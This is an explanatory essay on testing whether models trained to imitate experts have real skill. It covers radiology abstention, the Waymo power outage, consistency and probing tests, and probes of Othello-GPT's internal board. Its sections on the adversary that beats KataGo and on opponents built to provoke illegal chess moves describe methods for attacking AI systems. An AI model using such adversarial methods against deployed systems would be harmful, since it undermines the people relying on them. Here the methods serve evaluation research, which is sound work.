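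Claude Fable 5 had the best score for accuracy and confidence combined. Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct diagnoses, nearly as many as the radiologists, and Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing cases to a person. Several models would have scored much higher if they had abstained more often. Open-weight models and models trained for medicine tried to answer nearly every case, and were often wrong with medium or high confidence.

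The combined score can hide large differences in behaviour that would matter to a hospital. With a maximum of 10 points per case, a radiologist who gave 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones, all with full confidence, would score 1,000, the same as one who gave 100 right answers with full confidence and said "I don't know" on the other 100 cases.

The scoring is also quite lenient towards guessing. If a right answer earns as much as a wrong one loses, answering pays off on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In general, if a wrong answer costs k times as much as a right one earns, it pays to answer only when

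$$p > \frac{k}{k+1}$$

where p is the chance of being right. If a wrong diagnosis is nine times as bad as a right one is good, the model should abstain unless it is at least 90% sure. A model could therefore follow the best strategy for RadLE 2.0 and still guess far too often for a clinic. How often a model abstains can also depend on the wording of the option, as it did in the medical questions that Guo and colleagues altered.

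Most of these cases test difficulty rather than rarity. One case in the first version was acute appendicitis, a common illness. Datta and colleagues describe that set as deliberately biased towards complex cases, so a score of 57% doesn't mean that the model misreads 43% of the scans in an ordinary hospital. The revised test also measures whether a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. A clone may have trouble learning this from practitioners' records, which mostly consist of cases where somebody gave an answer.

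### The gorilla in the lung scan

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, in the last set of scans. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

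Most experts missed the gorilla, so a model that missed it too wouldn't thereby be shown to only match familiar patterns. Psychologists call the experts' lapse inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something unexpected while concentrating on a task. A model trained on radiologists' reports would probably learn to overlook whatever they overlook, since their reports leave it out.

The novices whom Drew and colleagues tested did worse than the experts, as none of them saw the gorilla. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found a case where the experts seemed to do worse. They asked 40 professional fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of fingerprints matched, and hid a gorilla in the last pair. Half of each group saw a small gorilla near the edge of a print. The others saw a large gorilla that looked like thickened ridges and covered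 most of the print.

| Hidden gorilla | Experts who noticed | Novices who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Small, near the edge | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Large, across the print | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The experts were much better at matching prints, with 93% of their matches correct compared with 69% for the novices. They also spent about twice as long on the print with the gorilla. Robson and Tangen think the experts missed the large gorilla because of their skill, since analysts learn to ignore thickened ridges, which depend on how hard a finger pressed and not on whose finger it was.

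The groups are small, and the difference disappears if we count only the people who mentioned the gorilla before anyone asked about it. The experts were about twice as old on average, and Robson and Tangen note that inattentional blindness can increase with age. They argue that a difference caused by age or motivation should also have appeared with the small gorilla, and it didn't.

Neither gorilla mattered to the task, so a tester who wants to measure competence should insert something an expert would need to act on. People miss these things too. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* covers five radiology papers, some of which used medically relevant unexpected findings, such as a large breast mass. It also reports that noticing one abnormality can make radiologists less likely to notice another. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven AI systems on 32 real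 cases and concluded that the models stop reading an image at the first finding. This is a serious fault in a medical system, but the models may share it with the people they learned from.

The model and the experts also need the same instructions. If a tester warns only the model about anomalies, it will look more observant than it is. RSNA's *Alarming New Study* (2026) describes an experiment in which 17 radiologists first rated the technical quality of X-rays without knowing that ChatGPT had generated some of them. When the researchers asked if they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% identified the fakes. Once they knew that the set contained fakes, they told real and fake images apart with 75% accuracy on average. Individual radiologists scored from 58% to 92% on the ChatGPT images, and four AI models scored from 57% to 85%.

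### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo's driverless taxis froze mid-ride, and that videos showed several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

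According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed the cars to pull over.

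If this account is right, the cars detected the anomaly and usually identified the right action. When in doubt, they requested help, which is what we would normally want. The failure came from how these parts worked together. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked well enough in smaller power cuts.

Abstention is only safe if somebody can respond in time, and requests for help tend to arrive together. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars that each ask for help once every 1,000 minutes, and its support team can answer five requests a minute. The team normally receives one request a minute. If a power cut makes each car ask every ten minutes, the team receives 100 requests a minute and the backlog grows by 95 every minute. Testing a single car at a junction without power would not reveal this problem.

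The 7,000 junction crossings are also weaker evidence of skill than they seem. Waymo's account doesn't say how many cars got stuck, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. Even if every car had crossed without trouble, the crossings would amount to a single trial of how the fleet copes with a citywide outage, because they all took place in one city during one power cut.

Even a long driving record contains few examples of a rare event. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles autonomously. An event that happens once in ten million miles would have occurred about 20 times. If the cars had handled all 20 perfectly, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate for this event would still be 14%. The uncertainty is probably greater, since the software would have changed over those miles.

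The power cut is weak evidence about imitation because Waymo's system is not simply a clone of human drivers. It does rely heavily on learning. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) describes a large model that takes in sensor data and produces driving actions. *Waymo AI* (Gravell) summarises an earlier company post as treating driving as a reinforcement learning problem, in which a learned driver practises in a learned simulator and a learned critic scores it. But in an August blog post, Waymo (2026) rejected purely end-to-end systems, which turn raw camera images directly into steering commands, and said it had added an independent layer to its own system. Waymo itself also chose the confirmation procedure. Human drivers don't radio for permission at a dark traffic light, so the cars can hardly have learned this by copying them.

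### Beating a Go program that beats everyone

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) searched for KataGo's weaknesses by training a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

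The adversary won nearly every game against KataGo, but amateurs can beat it. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture. People can easily learn to see the danger that this estimate misses.

KataGo chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, so Wang and colleagues tested whether more search would help. KataGo's developers also added positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked later versions and tried further defences. The search figure in the table is the number of search steps KataGo takes before each move. The rows for the defended versions show results after the researchers had trained the adversary further.

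| Version of KataGo | Search per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | None | 100% |
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| Defended, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Defended, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Defended, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

More search helps, but KataGo still lost most of its games when it searched ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer. Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer, and the same class of attack beat it.

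These percentages don't measure how often KataGo fails in ordinary play. Go enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo for years after its release in 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness during that time. A user who saw it play only normal opponents might never have seen the weakness. But once the attack was public, people could learn it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

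The defended version of KataGo from May 2023 shows that a clean test record can mislead. The original adversary won none of 50 games against it, which by the formula above puts the upper bound on KataGo's failure rate at about 6%, but only against that adversary. After more training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo was now searching much more deeply. A tester who repairs a fault therefore has to search for new failures, because replaying the old ones mostly tests whether the model has learned those particular cases.

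KataGo had no human games to imitate, so such a gap does not prove that a program was only imitating good players. KataGo learned by self-play, playing against itself and training its network to predict the moves its own search preferred and who would win. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness, because an opponent with identical habits may never explore these positions. The network could then learn a way of judging whether stones are safe that works in its own games but fails on rings.

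That is much like a shortcut in a clone. An exploitable gap is evidence of such a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the shortcut came from copying experts, or that the model lacks skill in other situations. To find out whether copying caused the shortcut, the tester should look at the model's wrong actions. An autopilot that holds the nose up after its engine stops is probably repeating the habit of the pilots, who held it up on every logged climb. KataGo's blunders don't fit that explanation, because even amateurs would avoid them.

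## Does the model behave as if it had one consistent picture of its domain?

Suppose two taxi drivers leave the same hotel. One drives two blocks north and then one block east, and the other drives one block east and then two blocks north. They end up at the same corner, so they can take the same streets from there. A model trained on drivers' directions might allow a left turn there after the first route but not after the second. Either answer could be right on its own, but no street map fits both.

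Testers look for contradictions by comparing a model's answers across many cases. The model must allow the same continuations after any two histories that lead to the same state, and it must distinguish histories that lead to different states. A model that always does this behaves as if it had a single world model, whatever is going on inside the network. A driver who knows where she is can work out a new route when a road is closed, but a model that has learned only which turns tend to follow which others may fail to find a route after one unexpected turn.

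### Why checking the next move isn't enough

The simplest check is whether the model's next step is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a variant of the game Connect-4 to show how weak this check can be. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the disks, makes an illegal move only if it picks a full column. If the grid has 1,000 rows, more than 99% of the possible boards have no full column, so the program's moves are legal more than 99% of the time.

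Vafa and colleagues treat a domain as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with a rule that determines whether each action is legal in a given state and, if so, which state comes next. A street map fits this description if the state is the driver's current intersection and destination.

Let q(s) be the state that a history s leads to, and let L(q) be the set of all continuations, of any length, that are legal from state q. Then

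$$q(s_1) = q(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; L(q(s_1)) = L(q(s_2))$$

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, implies that for any two different states in an automaton with no redundant states, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. The difference may take many steps to appear. For one pair of Connect-4 boards in the paper, the shortest continuation that separates them is four moves long.

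From this, Vafa and colleagues derive two kinds of measure. To measure compression, the tester picks a state and two histories that lead to it. The model generates 30 complete continuations after the first history, and the tester checks whether it also accepts them after the second. The model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. The pair of histories scores 0 if the model rejects any of the 30 continuations, and 1 otherwise.

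To test distinction, the tester picks histories that lead to two different states. Suppose four short continuations are legal from the first state but not from the second. The model treats five continuations as separating the states, and two of these are among the four. Its recall is 2/4, or 0.5, and its precision is 2/5, or 0.4.

### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to models that give directions in Manhattan. The city's taxi records contain only pick-up and drop-off points, so the researchers computed the routes on a map with 4,580 intersections. One training set contained the shortest routes. Another contained the shortest routes after the researchers randomly changed street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contained random routes. The practitioner in the first two sets is therefore a route-finding program, and the third set involves no skill.

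All three models gave legal directions for 96% to 99% of new trips, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time, but all three did much worse on consistency.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
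| Random | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The compression score is strict because all 30 continuations must agree. If 2.3% of continuations clashed at every corner, the chance of all 30 agreeing would be 0.977³⁰, or about 50%, so even the score of 0.50 could come from rare errors spread evenly across corners. But doubling the number of continuations would then cut the score to 0.25, and Vafa and colleagues found that changing the number made little difference. The errors are therefore more likely to be common at some corners and rare at others. In the shortest-route model, they were more common where more two-way streets met.

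Low distinction recall is partly what we would expect from a skilled navigator. The continuations that separate two corners can include pointless loops, and a model trained only on shortest routes should give these a tiny probability. This explanation works less well for compression, because the best route from a corner to a destination doesn't depend on how the driver reached the corner.

The researchers then forced detours on the models. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal one that left a way to reach the destination. The table shows how often the whole route was still legal.

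| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The drop to 69% is worse than it looks. The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only about a third of trips would include one. About 30% of trips failed, which suggests that the model, like other models trained to imitate flawless demonstrations, hardly ever recovered from a detour.

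The model trained on random routes handled most detours well, even though it failed the compression test half the time. So a model can contradict itself in ways that rarely matter for the job. Vafa and colleagues drew a map from this model's routes, using real streets wherever they fitted and inventing a street only when a route required one. The map included flyovers and streets labelled north-west that ran east. When they instead added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the model's errors, the map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the model's contradictions were more than occasional slips.

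They also tested language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. When two sets of clues leave the same seatings possible, a consistent solver would accept the same further clues after either set. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but scored only 0.21 on compression, the measure of this consistency. The highest score among the eight models was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. These models are old, and the test would be fairer if it also gave each model identical clues twice, to measure how often it contradicts itself by chance.

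### Teaching the model something new

A driver who knows the city can also use that knowledge for new tasks. If her company tells her that a few corners are in a new toll zone, she will expect the toll at those corners whichever route she takes. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* makes a similar point about physics, where Newton's ideas could be applied to new tasks.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, turned this into a test called the inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate from limited data in one way rather than another. Despite its name, the test doesn't read anything from inside the network. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

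1. Toss a coin for each state to label it 0 or 1, as if deciding which corners have a toll.
2. Train a copy of the model on 100 histories, each paired with the label of the state it leads to.
3. Record the labels that this copy predicts for other histories.
4. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels, starting from the original model each time.

The tester doesn't mark the predictions right or wrong, since a coin toss decides the label of any state that the examples left out. What matters is which predictions agree with each other:

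$$\text{R-IB} = P(\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_j \mid \text{same state})$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P(\hat{y}_i = \hat{y}_j \mid \text{different states})$$

Here ŷᵢ and ŷⱼ are the predicted labels for two histories. R-IB measures how often the model predicts the same label for histories in the same state, and D-IB measures how often it predicts different labels for histories in different states. In this invented example, four copies of a model predict tolls for three routes.

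| Copy | First route to corner A | Second route to corner A | Route to corner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two routes to corner A get the same label from three of the four copies, so R-IB is 0.75. Three of the eight comparisons between a route to A and the route to B give different labels, so D-IB is 3/8, or 0.375. A perfect model would have an R-IB of 1 and an average D-IB of 0.5, because coin tosses for two corners differ half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect. If random guessing scores 0 on R-IB and giving every route the same label scores 0 on D-IB, the example scores become 0.5 and 0.75.

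As with neutral and decisive edits, the tester needs both measures, since a model that predicts a toll everywhere respects states perfectly.

### A good Othello player with a poor score

Vafa and colleagues ran this test on five types of network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The state is the arrangement of tiles on the board. More than 99% of the trained networks' preferred moves were legal. For comparison, the researchers tested untrained networks with random starting values. They also trained every network on new questions about the board, such as which player has more tiles.

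| Network | Respects states | Distinguishes states | Correct on who has more tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.71 | 0.84 | 75% |
| Transformer, trained on Othello | 0.70 | 0.62 | 96% |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.47 | 0.90 | 82% |
| Mamba-2, trained on Othello | 0.65 | 0.69 | 97% |
| Recurrent network, untrained | 0.23 | 0.99 | 76% |
| Recurrent network, trained on Othello | 0.63 | 0.80 | 79% |

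By the first two measures, training on Othello did not improve the transformer's picture of the board. Yet it made the transformer far better at learning to identify which player had more pieces, which depends entirely on the board. The other four types of network also did better on all three new questions if they had first been trained on Othello.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that models with better inductive bias do better on such questions. They cite correlations with the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB), reported without plus or minus signs. Recalculating the accuracy correlations from the published scores gives almost exactly the reported sizes, but all three are negative, at about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. Much of the negative correlation comes from the untrained recurrent network, which has by far the highest ratio and some of the lowest accuracies. The experiment therefore does not support the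 claim that a better inductive bias score predicts better performance on new tasks.

The researchers are more convincing about what the networks learned instead, which seems to be mainly the parts of the board they needed for their training task. Two different Othello boards can have the same legal moves. The trained transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing such boards and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves, and all five networks scored higher on the second kind. When the researchers trained a Mamba network to reproduce the whole board, the boards it produced often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right moves. A clone of a practitioner might similarly learn to tell apart only those cases that the practitioner handled differently in the records.

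### Planetary orbits and a reply

The best-known experiment in the 2025 paper tested a model of planetary orbits, but a tester could apply the same method to a model of skilled work. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The inductive bias probe showed that the model had little tendency to extrapolate from that state. It often made different predictions for orbits in similar states and similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

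The researchers also trained the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet, then used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which omits the distance. When the researchers gave the true states to a simple method that copies the most similar known cases, the same search recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples. The training examples therefore contained enough information to recover the law, at least for a learner that was given the true states.

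Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, replied that the failure came from how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, neighbouring bins are as unrelated to the network as distant ones, so it has to learn which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the released model had learned this only roughly. It represented a circular orbit as four fuzzy clouds of points. Because the model couldn't measure distances accurately, it was unlikely to find a law that depends on distance.

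They measured the quality of this learned map by R², which is 1 when the true coordinates can be read off perfectly along a straight line. In smaller experiments on one-dimensional oscillations, they found that

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52 \, D^{-1.15} \, V^{1.33}$$

where D is the amount of training data and V is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins makes the shortfall about 2.5 times as large, while doubling the data divides it by about 2.2. Using fewer bins therefore helps, as does giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then build up from one prediction to the next, but adding noise to the training examples reduces this problem.

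Liu and colleagues report that with these changes and a long record of past positions, the transformer learned to fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler did. When they let it use only the most recent positions, it developed representations of Newton's forces. Both methods are consistent ways to predict an orbit, so a model can have a coherent picture that differs from the one the tester expects.

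The reply makes it doubtful that transformers in general fail to learn such laws from prediction, although nobody disputes that the original model predicted forces poorly. Liu and colleagues also used simpler orbits, because the sun's pull had the same strength in all of them, while the masses varied in the original experiment. They limited the network to recent positions because physicists already know that older positions add nothing, but nobody knows in advance how much of the past matters for a doctor or a tax adviser.

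### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, use a more modest standard called soundness. Let W(s) be the set of legal moves after a history s, and let m(s) be the move the model chooses. The model is sound if

$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

for every legal history after which a legal move exists. A sound model may ignore many legal moves as long as it never makes an illegal one. The definition also avoids the 1% threshold in Vafa and colleagues' 2024 measures, which Balogh and Jelasity criticise as arbitrary. Under that threshold, a small shift in probability from 1.1% to 0.9% can count as a contradiction.

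One illegal move is enough to disprove soundness, so Balogh and Jelasity built opponents that try to provoke one. The opponent plays White, makes only legal moves, and wins if the model replies with an illegal move or wrongly declares the game over. The strongest opponent examines each of its legal moves a and picks the one that maximises

$$\max_{b \notin W(sa)} M(b \mid sa)$$

where M(b | sa) is the probability that the model gives to the reply b after White plays a. It thus moves towards positions where the model gives a high probability to something illegal.

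They trained 24 chess models, combining six sets of games with four training methods, and started 1,000 games against each from ten-move openings in its training data. No model was sound. The table covers the six models that learned only to predict the next move in the record. Its last column uses a version of the strongest opponent that adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies.

| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary test games | Games with an error against random moves | Games with an error against the targeted opponent |
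|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100% |
| 2 million random | 99.14% | 85.4% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100% |
| 8 million by Stockfish against other engines | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million by people on Lichess | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

The models trained on 10 million random games and on Lichess games look equally good in ordinary tests, with about one illegal move in 700. The Lichess model does clearly better against the targeted opponent, but its advantage shrank when Balogh and Jelasity started the games with random legal moves instead of familiar openings. The original version of the strongest opponent succeeded against it in about 39% of games from familiar openings, 67% after 20 random moves, and 86% after 60. Much of the model's apparent soundness came from steering games back to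 the kinds of positions that people usually reach.

Some failures may have little to do with how well the models track the board. The training games had at most 150 moves, and many of the models became extremely unreliable after that point. Balogh and Jelasity take this as evidence that the models don't use an abstract picture of the board, since a player who keeps track of the pieces has no reason to suddenly become unreliable at move 151. But these networks also learn a separate code for each place in the sequence, and they had never trained on the later codes. Those untrained codes could ruin the moves of a network that had tracked the pieces correctly until then. They don't explain all the errors, because a second set of 24 models with a different architecture made most of its errors before move 150 and was even less sound.

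The same experiment tested whether the chess models rely on the board positions that probes can read from their internal activations. For the Lichess model, a probe on the last layer correctly identified what was on 97% of squares. Training a model and its probe together raised this accuracy to nearly 100%, but the model's moves were hardly any sounder.

Balogh and Jelasity then built an opponent that picks whichever legal move makes the probe's reading of the board worst. If the model relied on that reading to choose its moves, this should have led to many illegal ones. The opponent made the probe much less accurate, but it forced an error in only 54% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games, compared with 67% for purely random moves. In the Lichess model, about four in five of the illegal moves it provoked were also illegal on the board that the probe had read, so the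 model often chose a move that contradicted correct information available in the network.

The researchers conclude that, in most of their models, the boards read by probes have no causal role in the next move. That conclusion is reasonable for the last layer, the only one they tested. Earlier layers might use a representation of the board to work out the move, and the last layer might contain only what remains of that representation.

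### Is it better to learn from experts?

Vafa and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on random behaviour had a much better picture of their domain. Besides the Manhattan models, they tested two existing Othello models. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and the one trained on randomly generated games scored 0.98. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones, the championship model completed 5% of games legally, compared with 97% for the other.

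The likely reason is that experts avoid bad moves. If no expert ever makes a particular legal move in a given position, their games contain no evidence that it is legal. A model that only predicts their moves can't distinguish bad moves from illegal ones. Random games cover many more moves and positions, including the strange positions that a forced detour leads to.

The chess results seem to contradict this, since models trained on large sets of skilled games made fewer illegal moves than those trained on random games. But Vafa and colleagues' measures require a model to recognise foolish moves as legal, while a model can be sound without doing so. A model that has learned a narrow range of good moves can therefore be nearly sound in ordinary games and still be poor at recognising other legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity also compared the moves to which each model gave at least 1% probability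 with the full set of legal moves. On this measure, the models trained on random games agreed better with the rules, as Vafa and colleagues would have predicted.

Differences in data and model size also complicate the comparison. The random Manhattan routes contained about 39 times as much text as the shortest ones, and the model trained on them was about 17 times as large. The model trained on routes with traffic was as large as the random-route model and had about a third as much data, yet it scored only 0.05 for compression. Model size alone can't explain the difference, but the extra data could explain some of it.

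Balogh and Jelasity also trained models to spread their probability evenly over all the legal moves in each position, including positions from skilled games. The moves these models treated as legal matched the rules more closely. A developer could do something similar for a clone by asking practitioners which other actions were possible in a recorded case, and which of those they would reject. But a model trained only this way does not learn which moves are good, so it would also need the original demonstrations.

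### When nobody can list the states

One contradiction proves that a model's picture isn't perfectly consistent, but the model may still be useful. KataGo, for example, is a strong Go player even though it blunders with rings of stones. The targeted opponent's success rate is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't measure how often a model fails in ordinary work.

None of these experiments tested people, whose pictures of their own domains also contain contradictions. A commuter may sketch a map on which two parallel roads cross and still get home every day. The chess models are given only a list of moves, so the fairest human comparison would be a player who calls out moves without looking at a board. Even good players sometimes lose track of a piece when they play this way.

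Each of these tests also requires someone to know the true state, which is difficult even in chess. Two games can reach the same arrangement of pieces, but if the king moved and came back in one of them, castling is illegal in that game only. A tester who looked only at the board would wrongly count it as a contradiction if the model allowed castling in one game and not the other. In medicine, two patients may have the same test results today, but one's kidneys have been stable for years and the other's got worse last week. Doctors may have good reason to treat them differently, and nobody has a complete list of the differences that matter.

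A tester can still check part of a domain by asking experts to certify that two histories are equivalent for a particular decision. Singh and colleagues did something similar by retelling the same medical cases in different voices. Suppose doctors certify 200 pairs of notes that describe the same patient with the events in a different order, and the model recommends different treatments for 18% of the pairs. The tester should first give the model identical notes twice. If it changes its recommendation 5% of the time, chance accounts for about 5 of the 18 points. Then other doctors should read both versions of each case, several months apart. If they change their minds on 15% of the pairs, the model is about as consistent as they are. If they change their minds on only 2%, the order of events affects the model more than it affects experts.

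## Can such a picture be found inside the network?

A model that gives consistent directions through a city may have an internal map, or it may produce its answers some other way. Researchers with access to the network can look for the map directly. As the network processes a case, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use. Any information the network has computed about the case must be somewhere in these lists, and researchers use a probe to try to read one fact from them.

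Suppose a clone of the relief valve operator works from photographs of the control panel, and an engineer wants to know whether the network registers the pressure. The engineer runs the clone on 10,000 photographs with known pressures, saves the activations from one layer, and trains a probe to tell high pressure from normal. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

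where x is the list of activations and W is a table of weights with one row for each possible answer. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A nonlinear probe adds a small network of its own in between. Training changes only the probe and leaves the clone as it was. The engineer then scores the probe on new photographs.

A high score leaves open whether the clone computed the pressure, since the probe may have computed it from traces of the photograph that survive in the activations. Even if the clone did compute the pressure, it may not use the result when it sets the valve.

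### Did the probe do the work?

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a check on the first possibility. Its probes read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "run" might always count as an adjective. ELMo can't have learned these random tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

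| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real tags. But the second can memorise almost any set of labels, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%.

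*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe's success with random labels must come entirely from the probe. If a layer makes it very easy to read which word is present, even a simple probe can look up that word's random label, so selectivity depends partly on the network. Hewitt and Liang's own results fit this explanation. Their probes were slightly more accurate but less selective on ELMo's first layer than on its second, and Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

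Some control tasks give a cleaner result. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between whole sequences. On a parity task, probes trained on the shuffled labels stayed at chance (50%), while probes trained on the real labels scored almost 100%.

### Does the network use what the probe reads?

To answer the second question, the engineer edits the activations while the clone is running. With a linear probe, this can be as simple as

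$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

where v is the direction that the probe associates with high pressure and α sets the strength of the edit. The photograph still shows normal pressure. If the clone now opens the valve, the edited activity affects its decision. As with changes to a case, the engineer also needs a neutral edit, such as one of the same size in an unrelated direction.

A failed edit is harder to interpret because the network may hold a second copy of the pressure or recompute it in a later layer. For the same reason, a researcher who erases one direction and sees no change can't conclude that the network doesn't need the fact. The subtitle of *Refit the Probe* warns against treating that kind of erasure as a test of necessity.

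### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known search for an internal picture used Othello. On each move, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show the current board.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, without giving it the rules or the board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 games between people, mostly at championships. The move that the first version ranked highest was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the second. Memorised games can't explain the low error rate, because another copy trained without any games that began with one particular move of the four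 possible openings still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table shows the best accuracy in any layer. A probe that always predicted "empty" would score about 53%.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Trained on games between people | 76.4% | 90.6% |
| Trained on random legal games | 79.6% | 98.3% |

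The nonlinear probe gained almost nothing on the untrained network, so it could hardly have been calculating the board by itself. This doesn't show that Othello-GPT used the board, however. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to finding seeds laid out in a grid that matches your current game, left by whoever has been calling out legal moves. The seeds might still be decoration, which you could test by moving one and checking whether the next call changes to match.

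Li and colleagues did the equivalent by editing the activations until the probe's output for one disc changed. They had to repeat the edit over several layers because the next layer tended to restore the original disc. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from, so changing one layer may not be enough to control the result.

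If the edited board had N legal moves, "Emergent World Representations" took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the edits reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one, so a case with any errors has at least two, and at most 6% of the cases can have had errors. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have memorised a game containing such a board, so this is good evidence that it calculates legal moves from its internal board.

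However, the main version of Othello-GPT was trained on games of random legal moves, which require no skill, so its internal board is evidence only that it captured the rules.

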